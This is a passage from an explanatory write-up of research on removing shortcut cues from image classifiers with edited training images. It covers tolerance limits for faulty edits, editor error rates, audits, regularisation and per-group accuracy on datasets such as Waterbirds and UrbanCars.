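Edits that change the animal but keep the old label do more harm when another shortcut is still available. On the Waterbirds variant, Alavi randomised the backgrounds but left the watermark linked to the label. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4% with perfect edits, but 63.4% when 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class.

A faulty edit might leave a picture of a land bird with the label "water bird" and a watermark that usually accompanies water birds. Because only the watermark matches the label, training on such pictures weakens the network's reliance on the bird and rewards its reliance on the watermark.

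In the linear model, if the content points to the right label with probability *p* and a share *δ* of the edits change the content, that probability falls to

*p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ*.

All test groups stay right as long as *δ* is below

*δ\* = (p − r) ÷ (2p − 1)*,

where *r* is the combined strength of the uncovered cues, converted from log-odds to a probability. If the content is right 90% of the time and the only uncovered cue has log-odds of 1.0, then *r* is 0.73 and the limit is about 21% faulty edits. With no uncovered cues, *r* is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

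These limits are too high if one class is much rarer than the other, as in Alavi's data, where only 21% of the birds were water birds. The original formula predicted that training would tolerate up to 10% faulty edits with the background covered, and up to 50% with both cues covered. After the experiment contradicted this, Alavi revised the formula to account for the rare class, which lowered the limits to 3% and 21%. The revised limits match the results well, but they still need testing on new data. In the experiment with cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as the share of faulty edits rose, with no sharp limit.

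### Edits that change too little

Alavi also measured how often real image editors make mistakes. InstructPix2Pix, which redraws a whole picture according to a written instruction, altered the bird or car in at least 75% of its edits on three datasets. A second model checked whether the object was unchanged but still accepted many of the altered images, which made up between 39% and 81% of the edits it accepted.

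Masking the object and repainting only the area around it almost eliminated this damage, but the edits then often failed to change the cue. In the main experiment, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the true type of background. This somewhat understates the success rate, because some instructions, such as adding a sailboat, weren't meant to change it. Even in an earlier trial on Waterbirds that asked for a different background, the editor succeeded in only 53% of accepted edits.

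Failed edits leave the old shortcut in the training set. If the cat-and-dog collector assigns every picture a random medium but half of the edits fail, only half of the collection is restyled.

Shortcuts that remain or appear after style augmentation lower worst-group accuracy. Alavi's system looked for likely shortcuts by comparing images that the network misclassified, or nearly misclassified, with those it classified most confidently. It then changed the suspected cues, either with an image editor or with exact edits that swapped the background, watermark or neighbouring object.

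| Dataset | No edits | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds with a watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |

Generated edits helped on all three datasets, but much less than exact edits did. Part of the gap on the second dataset arose because the system that generated its own edits never changed the watermark. But generated edits did not help on CelebA, a collection of faces in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour. Worst-group accuracy there was 42.8% with them and 44.8% without.

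### Reducing the damage

Alavi recommends editing every training image, auditing the edits, regularising the network and reporting accuracy on every flipped group. The experiments support all four, some more strongly than others.

Editing every image matters most when the network has to learn the content from scratch. In the cats and dogs experiment, when the edits covered all four cues, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% if every image was edited and 40.3% if only half were. On the Waterbirds variant, which used a pretrained network, editing half of the images worked almost as well as editing all of them.

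An audit checks a sample of the edits that the automatic checker has accepted. Alavi inspected 50 edits of each kind and discarded any kind whose error rate could plausibly exceed 15%. On the Waterbirds variant, this excluded the edits that replaced the bird and raised worst-group accuracy from 85.6% to 98.2%. Alavi could judge these edits from the known composition of each picture, so the result doesn't show how well people would judge them.

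A sample of 50 edits is also too small if another shortcut is still not covered. If none of the 50 contains an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. An error rate of 5% was enough to cause a 30-point drop when only the background was covered. Ruling out a rate above 3% would take about 100 edits without an error, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300.

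*Regularising* means discouraging a network from fitting every training example exactly, for instance by keeping its weights small or stopping training early. With 5% faulty edits and only the background covered, worst-group accuracy was 63.4% with regularisation, compared with 47.2% without it and with three times as many passes through the data. Regularisation did not help when both cues were covered.

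Regularisation can even make things worse if some images are unedited. In the experiment with cats and dogs, Alavi edited half of the images for all four cues, with 10% of the edits faulty. Worst-group accuracy was 21.0% with regularisation and 69.7% without it. The shortcuts still worked on the unedited half, and the regularised network went back to using them. The collector should therefore edit every image first and treat regularisation as an extra precaution.

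Reporting results for every flipped group shows whether a remedy has reduced errors in one group but increased them in another. On UrbanCars, Alavi tested a method that retrains on the examples an early version of the network got wrong. It cut the accuracy drop for misleading backgrounds from 8.3 to 1.2 points, but the drop for misleading objects grew from 10.1 to 16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy alone would have hidden the larger drop for misleading objects, because it rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

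The number of groups doubles with each cue. If the cat-and-dog collector tests the medium, the background and a watermark, each with two versions, there are 16 groups, counting cats and dogs separately. At 60 pictures per group, that means 960 real test pictures, nearly half as many as in the original collection.
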